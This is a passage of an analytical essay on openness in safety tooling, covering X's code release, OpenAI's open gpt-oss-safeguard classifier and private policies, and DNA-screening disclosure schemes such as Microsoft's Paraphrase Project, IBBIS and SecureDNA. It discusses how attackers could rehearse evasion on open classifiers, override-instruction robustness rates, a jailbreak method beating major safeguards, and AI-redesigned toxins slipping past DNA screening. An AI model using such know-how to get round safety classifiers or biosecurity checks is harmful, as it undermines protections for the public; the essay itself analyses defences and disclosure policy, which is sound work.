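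Some of this may be coming. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to publish X's entire codebase "without exception" after a security review, and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matches it. The August release still left parts out, though according to Pensler, unnamed academics saw the code before its release.

X's record on access to data is worse than its record on code. In 2023, while publishing its algorithm, Twitter cut off most of the data access researchers had used to study the platform. CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, called the combination "transparency theater". European law gives vetted researchers a way to get platform data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaking the rules on researchers' access, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence.

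## OpenAI's open safety classifier and private policies

X published much of its hand-written code but not the trained model that makes most of the decisions. OpenAI did nearly the opposite on 29 October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a trained safety classifier that anyone can download and run, but did not publish the policies that its own products enforce. OpenAI could release one without the other because the classifier applies whatever policy its operator gives it.

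### A classifier that reads its rules

To build most classifiers, a company writes a policy, people label thousands of examples under it, and a model learns from those labels to tell allowed content from disallowed content. The model is not given the policy itself. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the model has to infer the rules from what the examples have in common. If the company changes a rule, it has to retrain the model.

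An operator uses gpt-oss-safeguard in four steps:

1. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language. It defines the key terms, describes what breaks the rules and what doesn't, and gives a few examples close to the line.
2. The operator's software sends the model this policy together with a piece of content, such as a forum post.
3. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies to the post.
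4. The model returns a label in the format the operator asked for, such as 0 or 1, or the number of the broken rule.

The operator then decides what to do with the label. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum can write a page of rules instead of collecting and labeling many such posts to train a classifier. If the moderators later decide to allow discussion of cheats that no longer work, they can add a sentence to the policy, and the model will apply it to the next post.

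OpenAI wrote its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an organisation that develops free safety software. It recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. The guide's sample spam policy has grades from ordinary messages to phishing. The policy contains no numerical limits, such as how many messages an account may send, so a spammer would learn little from it.

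Reading a policy takes time. In *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) found that specialised classifiers matched large general models at moderating content and were about five times as fast. Qwen3Guard, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and took 0.19 seconds per request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the general model behind the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 93.5% and took 0.72 seconds. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers ran the models. They also left out borderline requests, where OpenAI expects reasoning to help most.

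### Safety Reasoner and the filters before it

OpenAI developed this method for its own private model, Safety Reasoner. It trained the model on labelling tasks and rewarded judgments that matched those of human experts. Because staff can change a policy without retraining the model, OpenAI often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Safety Reasoner checks output in stages and blocks unsafe results in OpenAI's image generator and its video app, Sora 2. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation.

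Checking everything with Safety Reasoner would be too slow and expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that flag anything that might be relevant. These are set to miss as little as possible, even if they also flag a lot of harmless material. Safety Reasoner then checks only the flagged material. In some products it runs in the background, so users don't have to wait and OpenAI can still step in if something unsafe is found.

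As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of a million messages break a policy. The fast filter selects 20,000 messages, including 980 of the violations, so Safety Reasoner has to process only 2% of the traffic. If it correctly flags 90% of the violations it receives, the two together catch 882 of the 1,000.

A message gets through if either the filter or Safety Reasoner misses it. Keeping the filter secret therefore gives little protection against someone who already knows how to fool Safety Reasoner. An attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's other defences, which include training its main models to refuse harmful requests.

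### What OpenAI released and what it kept

| Part | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters | Released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and deploy them |
| Guide to writing policies | Released, with a sample spam policy |
| Test results | Released in a technical report |
| Safety Reasoner | Withheld, but described |
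| Policies that OpenAI's products enforce, and the examples that go with them | Withheld |
| Fast filters, their thresholds and how they fit together | Withheld, apart from an outline |

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the release as a chance to study "a moderation model currently used in some of the most consequential products". OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard more narrowly, as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, and reports separate scores for the two. Someone who finds a bias in the open model therefore can't assume that ChatGPT's safeguards have the same bias.

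Signal and X both explained why they withheld parts of their systems, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement why it kept its policies private. Safety is a plausible reason for withholding some of them. Safety Reasoner sorts answers about biology using a detailed list of categories, which could show readers what OpenAI considers most dangerous, much as a blocklist of weapons terms would. This argument is weaker for subjects such as harassment, where other companies already publish long rulebooks. Meta's content policy, for example, has 26,298 words, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026).

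### How much the missing parts matter

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the open and private models on three tests. The first uses OpenAI's own policies. The second uses examples that OpenAI published in 2022, and the third uses ToxicChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot. The second and third tests report F1 scores, which are high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

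| Model | Several internal policies at once | ToxicChat | 2022 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a general model | 43.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the safety training | 32.5% | 76.7% | 80.4% |

The scores in the first column are low because OpenAI gave the model several policies with each text and counted its answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. If a model were right 90% of the time on each of five policies, and its mistakes were independent, it would score 59%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. With ten, on the same assumption, a score of 46.3% would mean the model was right about 92.6% of the time on each policy, and Safety Reasoner's 52.2% would mean about 93.7%.

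By this measure, the public got most of the benefit of OpenAI's training. The larger open model closes about 70% of the gap between gpt-oss-120b and Safety Reasoner, and on the two public sets it is at most two points behind Safety Reasoner. But OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat the first test without the private policies and the correct answers.

An independent test was much less favourable. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to list exactly which rules each conversation broke. In the simplest policies, each rule applied independently. The next set added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could cancel or tighten another. The hardest set used the same kinds of rules but expressed them through invented concepts that would be new to any model.

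| Rules in the policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| With invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

When rules depended on each other, the open model was completely right about a whole policy only 2.0% of the time. Its score rose to 42.3% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected it. The weights were the same, so the improvement came entirely from how the researchers arranged the task. Under the same easier conditions, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 28.4%, and the best open classifier from another developer scored 6.2%.

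OpenAI has probably learned a lot about arranging such tasks from running Safety Reasoner, and a small platform would benefit from knowing more of it. The guide includes some advice, such as shortening each policy when there are several, and a warning that each additional policy makes the model slightly less accurate. A fuller account of how to break up a complicated policy would help many defenders and reveal very little to attackers about any particular platform.

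The wording of a policy also affects how models apply it. When Majumdar and colleagues tested general-purpose models on posts from the social network Bluesky, adding detailed enforcement rules to short definitions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Only about 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts broke the rules, so the exact gain is uncertain. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers used rules from Hive instead, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically.

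### The policies OpenAI published later

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI released six policies meant to protect teenagers. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn a general aim into precise rules. Developers can give the policies directly to gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model.

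OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* also contains test examples for each policy. A developer who changes a rule can rerun them to see whether the classifier got better or worse. This makes the release more useful than the rules alone, since a sentence that looks harmless can have unexpected effects on a model's decisions.

Outside organisations, including everyone.ai and the child safety group Common Sense Media, helped to write the policies. Since then, everyone.ai has written its own policy about teenagers becoming too dependent on an AI system. Supporters of openness hope for this kind of reuse, but the example doesn't show how many products adopted either set of rules.

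The teen policies made part of the withheld layer public, but it is hard to tell how much. OpenAI says they draw on its internal experience and do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards. A reader can't tell whether ChatGPT's rule on dangerous challenges, for example, is the same as the published one, stricter or looser.

In November 2026, OpenAI took a different approach with another safety system, a classifier that detects previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. Organisations can use it free of charge, but only if OpenAI approves their application. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), they must be able to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. ROOST connected the classifier to Coop, its free software for reviewing and reporting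 content, so that small organisations can meet this condition.

OpenAI restricted the classifier but published its test results in a document that ROOST calls the first for a classifier of this kind. Citing those results, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups listed. They argue that other suppliers' classifiers may be just as uneven, but nobody can check because those suppliers publish no results.

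Two of the five writers work with ROOST, which helped with the launch, so their praise isn't independent. Their argument for publishing the figures is still strong. A platform that knows about the gap can send more images to human reviewers, and publication puts pressure on OpenAI to close the gap. Average detection rates help an offender much less than a private copy of the classifier would.

### Whether the open model helps attackers

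A week after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, the Fortune article *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reported that experts disagreed about the risks. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said releasing the models could help defenders but also attackers, who could more easily find ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards.

The risk is clearest for companies that use gpt-oss-safeguard, since attackers can test messages on their own copy of the model. But attackers don't have the company's policy, and a message that passes under a guessed policy may fail under the real one. Keeping the policy private therefore gives the company some of the protection that a secret key would.

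Keeping a policy private gives weak protection, though, because outsiders can guess much of it. Most platforms publish at least a summary of their rules, and people can see many of the decisions. In the Bluesky study, the best model did almost as well with examples of past decisions (an F1 score of 0.59) as with the written policy (0.60). Someone who collects enough of a platform's decisions may therefore be able to imitate its policy without reading it. If a company uses one of OpenAI's published policies unchanged, attackers can simply read it.

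OpenAI's own products face a less direct risk, since attackers can practise only on gpt-oss-safeguard, a related model, and not on Safety Reasoner itself. Nolan notes that attacks developed on open models sometimes also work on closed ones. Fenaux and colleagues' image experiments suggest that it helps to practise on a model with the same kind of defence as the target. Neither finding shows how often an attack that fools gpt-oss-safeguard would also fool Safety Reasoner.

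OpenAI's published risk assessment doesn't address whether gpt-oss-safeguard helps somebody evade a classifier. It relies on an earlier OpenAI study, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, in which researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI decided that the results also applied to gpt-oss-safeguard because it had added no training data on those subjects. That is a reasonable way to assess whether the model could help somebody make a weapon.

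OpenAI could measure how much the open model helps attackers by having testers prepare attacks with and without it, then try both sets on Safety Reasoner. Publishing the two success rates would show the difference without revealing the attacks.

Vasilios Mavroudis, a principal research scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, expected "some kind of short-term pain" but stronger defences in the long term, because researchers around the world could look for weaknesses. He also thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own products low, since it has other safeguards and employs people to test them.

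His argument depends on how easily someone can fix what the researchers find. If gpt-oss-safeguard misses an insult because the policy doesn't mention it, the operator can add an example the same day. If the model is at fault, somebody has to retrain it, and every operator has to install the new version. OpenAI commits on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page to using feedback from ROOST's community in future releases, but the old version will stay in circulation. ROOST presents this as an advantage because nobody can take the tool away from its users. However, attackers keep their copies too.

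OpenAI's technical report shows one weakness that needs this slower kind of repair. One test measured how often the models kept following the operator's instructions when a user's message was written to override them. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model did so 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the general model it came from. The larger safeguard model did so 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for its general model. OpenAI considers this less important for a classifier, since users aren't supposed to chat with it. But a classifier reads text written by the people it is meant to catch, and some of them will try to influence its decision. The test used ordinary chat, so the rates may differ when the models classify posts.

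Robert Trager, codirector of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so developers might as well have a free tool that stops less determined people. His team had accidentally found a method that got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. Another publication would give little uplift to anyone who already has such a method, because it could raise their success rate from about 95% to at most 100%, a factor of about 1.05.

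But most people don't have the method, and their success rate may be far lower. The release would do more harm than Trager expects if a skilled attacker used the open model to develop an attack that unskilled people could copy. His argument is strongest for small companies that would otherwise have no classifier, because even a filter that experts can evade is an improvement for them. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's own products, which had Safety Reasoner before the release and gained no protection from publishing a similar model.

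Nolan also reports a worry that the release could give companies a false sense of security. The *SafePyramid* results support this worry. A company could paste in a long policy full of exceptions, see sensible answers on a few simple posts, and not realise how often the model misapplies the policy elsewhere. This problem has little to do with openness, since keeping the weights private wouldn't have made the model better at following such a policy and would have made independent tests harder to run.

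### Who decides what counts as safe

Hugging Face, which hosts the model for download, welcomed the release, though its *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) argues that "transparency has reached the technical layer, but not yet the normative one". When a few companies write the rules in private, the people affected can't see or challenge the rules' blind spots.

When ChatGPT refuses a request, the user may want to know whether the rule is bad or the system misapplied a good one. The weights of gpt-oss-safeguard don't help the user find out, but OpenAI's private policy would. If the policy banned all discussion of a certain drug, for example, doctors could argue for an exception, and if it already contained that exception, they could complain that the system had misapplied the policy.

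Publishing the policy wouldn't settle every dispute, because models can apply the same rules differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave two open models the same Bluesky policy and prompted them to cite the parts that supported their decisions. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions. A person challenging a decision would need to see the model's reasoning as well as the rules. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, but users see it only if the operator shares it. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't match the policy.

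For many subjects, OpenAI could publish the rules and the main exceptions but keep borderline examples private. Honest users would learn what OpenAI forbids and why, while people trying to get around the rules would still have to find the exact boundary themselves.

John Thickstun, who also criticised X's releases, raised a different concern in a VentureBeat interview that Nolan quotes. Thickstun argued that any safety standard reflects the values of the organisation that creates it. If the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, he said, it would risk "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety" and cutting short research into the safety needs of different uses of AI.

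ROOST answers that gpt-oss-safeguard lets organisations "bring your own policy", so they don't have to accept OpenAI's rules. This is an advantage over classifiers with fixed categories, which build in much more of their makers' views. But a model that applies other people's rules may still have biases of its own. At a hackathon that ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held in December 2025, one team tested whether gpt-oss-safeguard would call controversial statements good when given no policy. Outsiders could run this test only because they had the weights. *Open Collaboration in Action* (Chang, Jernite and Shen) lists the project but doesn't report its result.

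The *SafePyramid* tests also suggest that the classifier's accuracy depends on which rules an operator chooses. Even when the larger open model received one rule at a time, its score fell from 42.3% to 8.0% when the policies used invented concepts. GPT-5.5 had a similar drop, so the problem isn't specific to OpenAI's safety training. The invented concepts were deliberately extreme, but a community with unusual rules will probably get less accurate moderation than one whose rules are familiar to the model.

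The teen policies could also spread OpenAI's views, because a developer with no safety staff may find it convenient to use the policies exactly as published, despite OpenAI's advice to adapt them. Common Sense Media hopes the policies will set a "safety floor" for the industry. That would protect teenagers using products that currently have no such rules, but it would also give OpenAI's choices a great deal of influence.

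There was little sign of such dominance in the first weeks. Chang and colleagues reported that gpt-oss-safeguard had passed 40,000 downloads a month by December 2025, while one older classifier for sexual images had 90.5 million. Developers could also choose open safety models from Google, Meta, Nvidia and others.

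## Restricted access to DNA-screening code and data

OpenAI approves each organisation that wants its classifier for child abuse images. A year earlier, in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft set up a similar arrangement for its research on the software that DNA manufacturers use to check their orders. The team had found a way past that software and helped to repair it. Its paper in *Science* describes the work, but anyone who wants the full data or code has to apply.

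### How companies screen DNA orders

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the scientist sends a sequence to a manufacturer and receives a vial of genetic material within days. Before making the DNA, the manufacturer runs software that compares the sequence with a database of toxins and dangerous microbes. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce, and anything that matches closely enough goes to further review. The manufacturer also checks who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the order fits the stated research.

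Like a spam filter, DNA-screening software has an engine, thresholds and a list of what to look for. But a screening failure could help somebody make a toxin or start an epidemic, which is much worse than letting through an annoying message.

Most large DNA manufacturers screen orders voluntarily. Their industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had more than 40 members in ten countries by 2025. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, put the members' share of the world's DNA synthesis at about 80%. On 5 November 2026 the US government introduced new rules on synthetic DNA. Scientists with federal funding will have to buy from approved suppliers that screen both orders and customers, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The government will phase in this requirement over 340 days. It doesn't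 cover privately funded buyers, and NTI, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, asks Congress to close that gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Very few people seem to attack this system. Twist Bioscience, a major manufacturer, referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. James Diggans, who runs the company's biosecurity programme, thinks the number of people trying to misuse DNA may be close to zero.

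In Swire's model, a hidden defence lasts longest when attacks are rare, so secrecy should work better for DNA screening than it does against spam. But rare attacks also leave manufacturers with almost no evidence of whether their screening works. Signal can watch spammers get past its filter every day, whereas a DNA company has to rely on friendly researchers to attack its software and report what happens. The researchers' results are therefore unusually valuable to defenders.

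### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure but screening software no longer recognized it. They called this kind of rewriting "paraphrasing."

Wittmann generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin, and DNA companies ran them through their screening software. Nearly all passed. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies writes one of the screening programs, tested 10,000 versions and told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, that they went through "like a hot knife through butter" (*Preventing the next bioweapon*). A White House biosecurity official who saw the workshop paper advised Horvitz not to hand it out.

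The team followed coordinated disclosure and worked privately with the companies that could fix the problem. Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft podcast that the major screening programs had a patch within a week or two. To find out whether the patches worked for more than ricin, the team generated more than 75,000 variants of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses.

| | Original software | Patched software |
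|---|---|---|
| Ricin variants | Almost none detected | Detected after the first patches |
| Variants of all 72 proteins that seemed most likely to work | Varied by program, with some flagging barely any | Almost all detected, with a small fraction still missed |

In July 2024, after about ten months of confidential work, the team told the whole industry group about the weakness and where to get the updated software. IBBIS, a non-profit that took part in the study, now reports that its own screening program catches more than 97% of AI-redesigned proteins.

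Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. Wittmann and other researchers have since run a laboratory study with harmless proteins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) take that study as evidence that today's design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the patched programs. In their own follow-up, they tested the patched programs on short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four did well without any change, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools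 get better, because it depends on a new sequence resembling a known one.

### Why *Science* rejected the first version

The team spent a few weeks on the repair and one and a half to two years deciding what to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others thought that any detail could help an attacker.

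The first manuscript left out the sensitive parts, and *Science* rejected it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since an attacker needs much the same information as a scientist to repeat the experiment.

A few years earlier, another team faced this problem after an AI program designed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would act like nerve agents. The team published a warning and withheld the structures. Withholding them prevents their misuse, but readers can't check much of the work, and people who build defences get little information they can use.

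As a compromise, Horvitz's team proposed that the article describe the study and that a third party give the remaining data and code to scientists with a good reason to have them. This satisfied *Science* because qualified researchers could still check the results, even though the public could not. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says this was the first time, to the company's knowledge, that a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage hazardous information.

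The arrangement also made the public article more informative. Tessa Alexanian, then technical lead at IBBIS and one of the article's authors, said the team restored a lot of information to the final version that was missing from its preliminary version of December 2024. Even the earlier version had impressed scientists who were used to warnings about AI and biology backed by little data.

### How the IBBIS scheme works

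The third party is IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. NTI (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, launched it in February 2024 as an independent organisation with headquarters in Geneva. A request goes through four steps:

1. A researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
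3. If the committee approves it, the researcher signs an agreement written for that material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS releases the material that the agreement covers.

If the committee refuses a request, IBBIS sends the applicant the reasons and invites a reply. Alexanian said the team had modelled the process on the checks DNA companies run on customers and had thought mainly about what should rule somebody out. Most people with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should be able to get the data.

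Microsoft says the tiers range from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and critical software. Alexanian described three kinds of restricted material and how each might help an attacker.

| Restricted material | Work it could save an attacker |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Generating them |
| The same sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Generating them and finding out which ones pass |
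| The code that produced them | Building the whole system from public tools |

The team sorted the material by whether publishing it would change the risk, given what people could already do with public tools. The concept of uplift rests on the same comparison, which Alexanian said allowed the team to publish more. Beal applied similar reasoning when the team decided whom to tell about the project. He said that if people could repeat the experiment within a few hours, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

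The results are probably also more sensitive than the sequences alone because a list of sequences that got past the old software remains useful against companies that haven't installed the patch, though it is of little use against those that have. Companies outside the industry group may be slow to update. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the person who found the flaw eventually publishes it, because users can protect themselves by installing the fix. With DNA screening, a manufacturer that ignores the fix puts other people at risk.

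The agreement with IBBIS provides for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for handing the scheme to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft doesn't say how anyone would decide that the risk had fallen. A fixed review every year or two, with a published decision, would make it harder to keep material restricted out of habit.

There are no public figures on how many people have applied for access or how many IBBIS has approved. Alexanian hoped in 2025 that "a number of people" would get access, and that those who didn't would explain what went wrong. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell whether the scheme lets scientists reproduce the study in practice. The 2026 follow-up doesn't settle this, because it came from largely the same team, and its supplementary data are also available only through IBBIS. Publishing the number of requests, the approval rate, the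 applicants' countries and the average wait would reveal nothing about any toxin.

### An open screening program from the same organisation

IBBIS restricts the Paraphrase Project's data, but it publishes its own screening program, Commec, in full. IBBIS says Commec is the only actively maintained screening program with completely open code and databases. Companies in the United States, the European Union and China use it. It runs without an internet connection, which suits makers of benchtop DNA printers and manufacturers that don't want to send customers' orders outside the company.

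The two policies are consistent. Commec looks mainly for organisms and toxins that governments already regulate, so an attacker would learn little from its database that isn't in the regulations. The Paraphrase Project's results show how well particular disguised sequences evaded particular screening tools, which nobody could learn from the regulations.

Commec is popular with people who test defences, including teams at leading AI companies and safety researchers in the United States and China, because it is fully open. They can see why it flagged a sequence and try a change without asking permission. But an attacker can also run a private copy as often as they like, whereas testing a manufacturer's screening by placing orders would mean giving a name and address each time.

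IBBIS also acknowledges that it can't make users install updates and that it has been reluctant to add "non-obvious" sequences to the database. It doesn't spell out the danger, but readers could learn about little-known hazards from a public list. IBBIS has considered giving only authorised users the detailed annotations, and issuing licence keys that expire so that users have to update. Either change would make Commec a partial release.

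### Hiding the hazard list with cryptography

SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, takes another approach. Its software is open source, but its hazard list is secret. Customers' orders are secret too, because a new sequence may be valuable. Baum and colleagues explain how it compares the two without showing either side the other's information:

1. The manufacturer's computer cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each piece with a random number.
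2. A group of key servers scrambles the disguised pieces with a secret key, without learning what they are.
3. The manufacturer's computer removes the random number. This leaves a code that is always the same for the same piece of DNA and the same key.
4. The computer sends these codes to a database that contains the hazard list, scrambled with the same key. If any codes match, the manufacturer gets a warning.

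SecureDNA divides the key among five servers, and using it takes any three of them working together. An attacker who breaks into two servers learns nothing about the key, and would have to break into a third before the operators next redistribute it, which they do every week or two.

SecureDNA follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than most detectors can. It comes close to protecting its hazard list with a single replaceable key, which Schneier thought impossible for airport screening. But if the list itself leaked, changing the key wouldn't make it secret again. Anyone who can submit sequences also learns something from each answer, so SecureDNA limits how quickly each user can submit them.

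In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) used SecureDNA's published code to find a weakness in how parts of the system identify each other. SecureDNA fixed the weakness in its next main version. The researchers couldn't examine the monitoring code that SecureDNA keeps private.

Baum and colleagues also tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. It raised 30 false alarms, about one in 5,000. They estimate that at current volumes it would wrongly refuse about four sequences a day worldwide. Laboratories with permission to work on a dangerous organism can attach a digital certificate to their order so that the system doesn't block it. The servers would cost the foundation about $15,000 to $30,000 a year.

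A secret list creates an accountability problem. Baum and colleagues suggest that governments could one day use the system to screen for new threats without publicly admitting they know about them. That would avoid drawing attention to the threats, but a laboratory whose order matched a secret entry might never learn why it matched, and outsiders couldn't check that the entry belonged on the list. An independent panel with access to the list could review complaints while keeping the list secret.

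| | Commec | SecureDNA | Paraphrase Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Public | Public, except for some monitoring | By application |
| Sensitive data | Public | Hidden by cryptography | By application |
| What defenders can do without approval | Run, inspect and change everything | Inspect the code | Read the article |
| Main weakness | Attackers can practise on a private copy | Outsiders can't check the list | Approved users may leak their copies |

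SecureDNA's method works because a manufacturer needs only a yes-or-no answer. It wouldn't work for someone who wants to study the Paraphrase Project's sequences and design better screening, because they would have to see the sequences themselves.

### Rules for other tools and data

NTI has proposed a more general version of tiered access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, January 2026), which sorts AI tools for biology into four risk levels. The lowest level includes a program that predicts whether two proteins will stick together. The highest includes a model trained on the genomes of dangerous microbes and checked against new laboratory data about what different variants do.

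The checks also depend on whether a user downloads the whole tool or sends requests to a copy that the developer runs.

| Risk level | To download the whole tool | To use a copy run by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | No check | No check |
| 2, low | Identity and a relevant affiliation | No check |
| 3, medium | Also a reason to use it | Identity and a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | Also a specific project that needs it | Also a reason to use it |

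An institutional email address might be enough to get access to a low-risk tool. For a high-risk one, the developer might check funding documents and call a colleague of the applicant. Carter and Butchello ask for less vetting when the developer runs the tool, because the developer can then watch for strange requests, keep the safeguards switched on and cut off a user. The developer can't do this with a downloaded copy. AI companies use similar reasoning when they limit who can use the models that are best at finding software flaws.

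A hosted service can also reach more people than open release, since many biologists have neither the computers nor the programming skills to run a large model themselves. But Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected the computers and staff for such a service to be expensive.

A month later, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed in *Science* to control some of the data that developers use to train such models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises their five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, named after the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each level adds to the controls of the one below. The strictest controls would apply to a narrow class of new data about viruses, especially data that connect a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how severe a disease it causes. Most biological data would stay open.

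The proposal assumes that a model without the data will be worse at the dangerous task. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out viral data. This is consistent with what O'Brien and colleagues found when they filtered the training data of language models. The hardest case would be a new epidemic, when scientists everywhere need data about the virus immediately. A system of data levels would need a quick way to lower the data's level, and someone on call with the authority to do it.

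These levels would have little effect on the Paraphrase Project's material, most of which concerns toxins. They would apply before anyone trains a model, but Microsoft's team used models that were already public. Nobody can withdraw those models, so the team could restrict only what it had made with them.

### Gatekeepers and their interests

Under the IBBIS scheme, a small group decides who can check a scientific result, and some of its members have a stake in that result. Alexanian co-wrote the article while working at IBBIS, whose screening program was part of the study. Microsoft led the study and gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme. There is no sign that IBBIS has refused a critic, and its promise to give reasons is a safeguard. But a refused applicant can appeal only to IBBIS. *Science*, which accepted the arrangement, could appoint an outsider to hear appeals.

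The biosecurity field is also small. The funder Sentinel Bio paid for NTI's framework and is now hiring Alexanian. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets "strategic ambiguity" as a goal, meaning that published information shouldn't let an attacker work out which manufacturers might fill a dangerous order. That is sensible, but it also protects careless manufacturers from criticism. The 2026 follow-up, for instance, identifies the screening programs only by number, so a manufacturer choosing one can't learn from it which did best. IBBIS could tell manufacturers privately.

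### Money and leaks

Microsoft intends its endowment to pay for the access scheme permanently. IBBIS has no such support for Commec, the program that manufacturers use to screen orders. In 2026 it appealed for at least $206,000 to fund another year of development and said that without new money Commec would go into maintenance mode in November. The restricted data therefore have more secure funding than the open screening program they are meant to improve. New design tools keep appearing, so a screening program that is no longer developed will gradually miss more. Diggans would like the Paraphrase tests repeated every six months, which would also need funding.

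A non-disclosure agreement can deter a scientist who has a career to lose, but it can't recover a file from a stolen laptop. Approving more users helps more research but also makes a leak more likely. If each user had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of losing control of the material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with ten users and about 40% with fifty.

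IBBIS could reduce this risk by keeping some of the material on its own computers. A company that wanted to test a new screening program could send it to IBBIS, which would run it on the restricted sequences and return only the score. Some researchers would still need the sequences themselves to find out why a program failed, but IBBIS would give out fewer copies.

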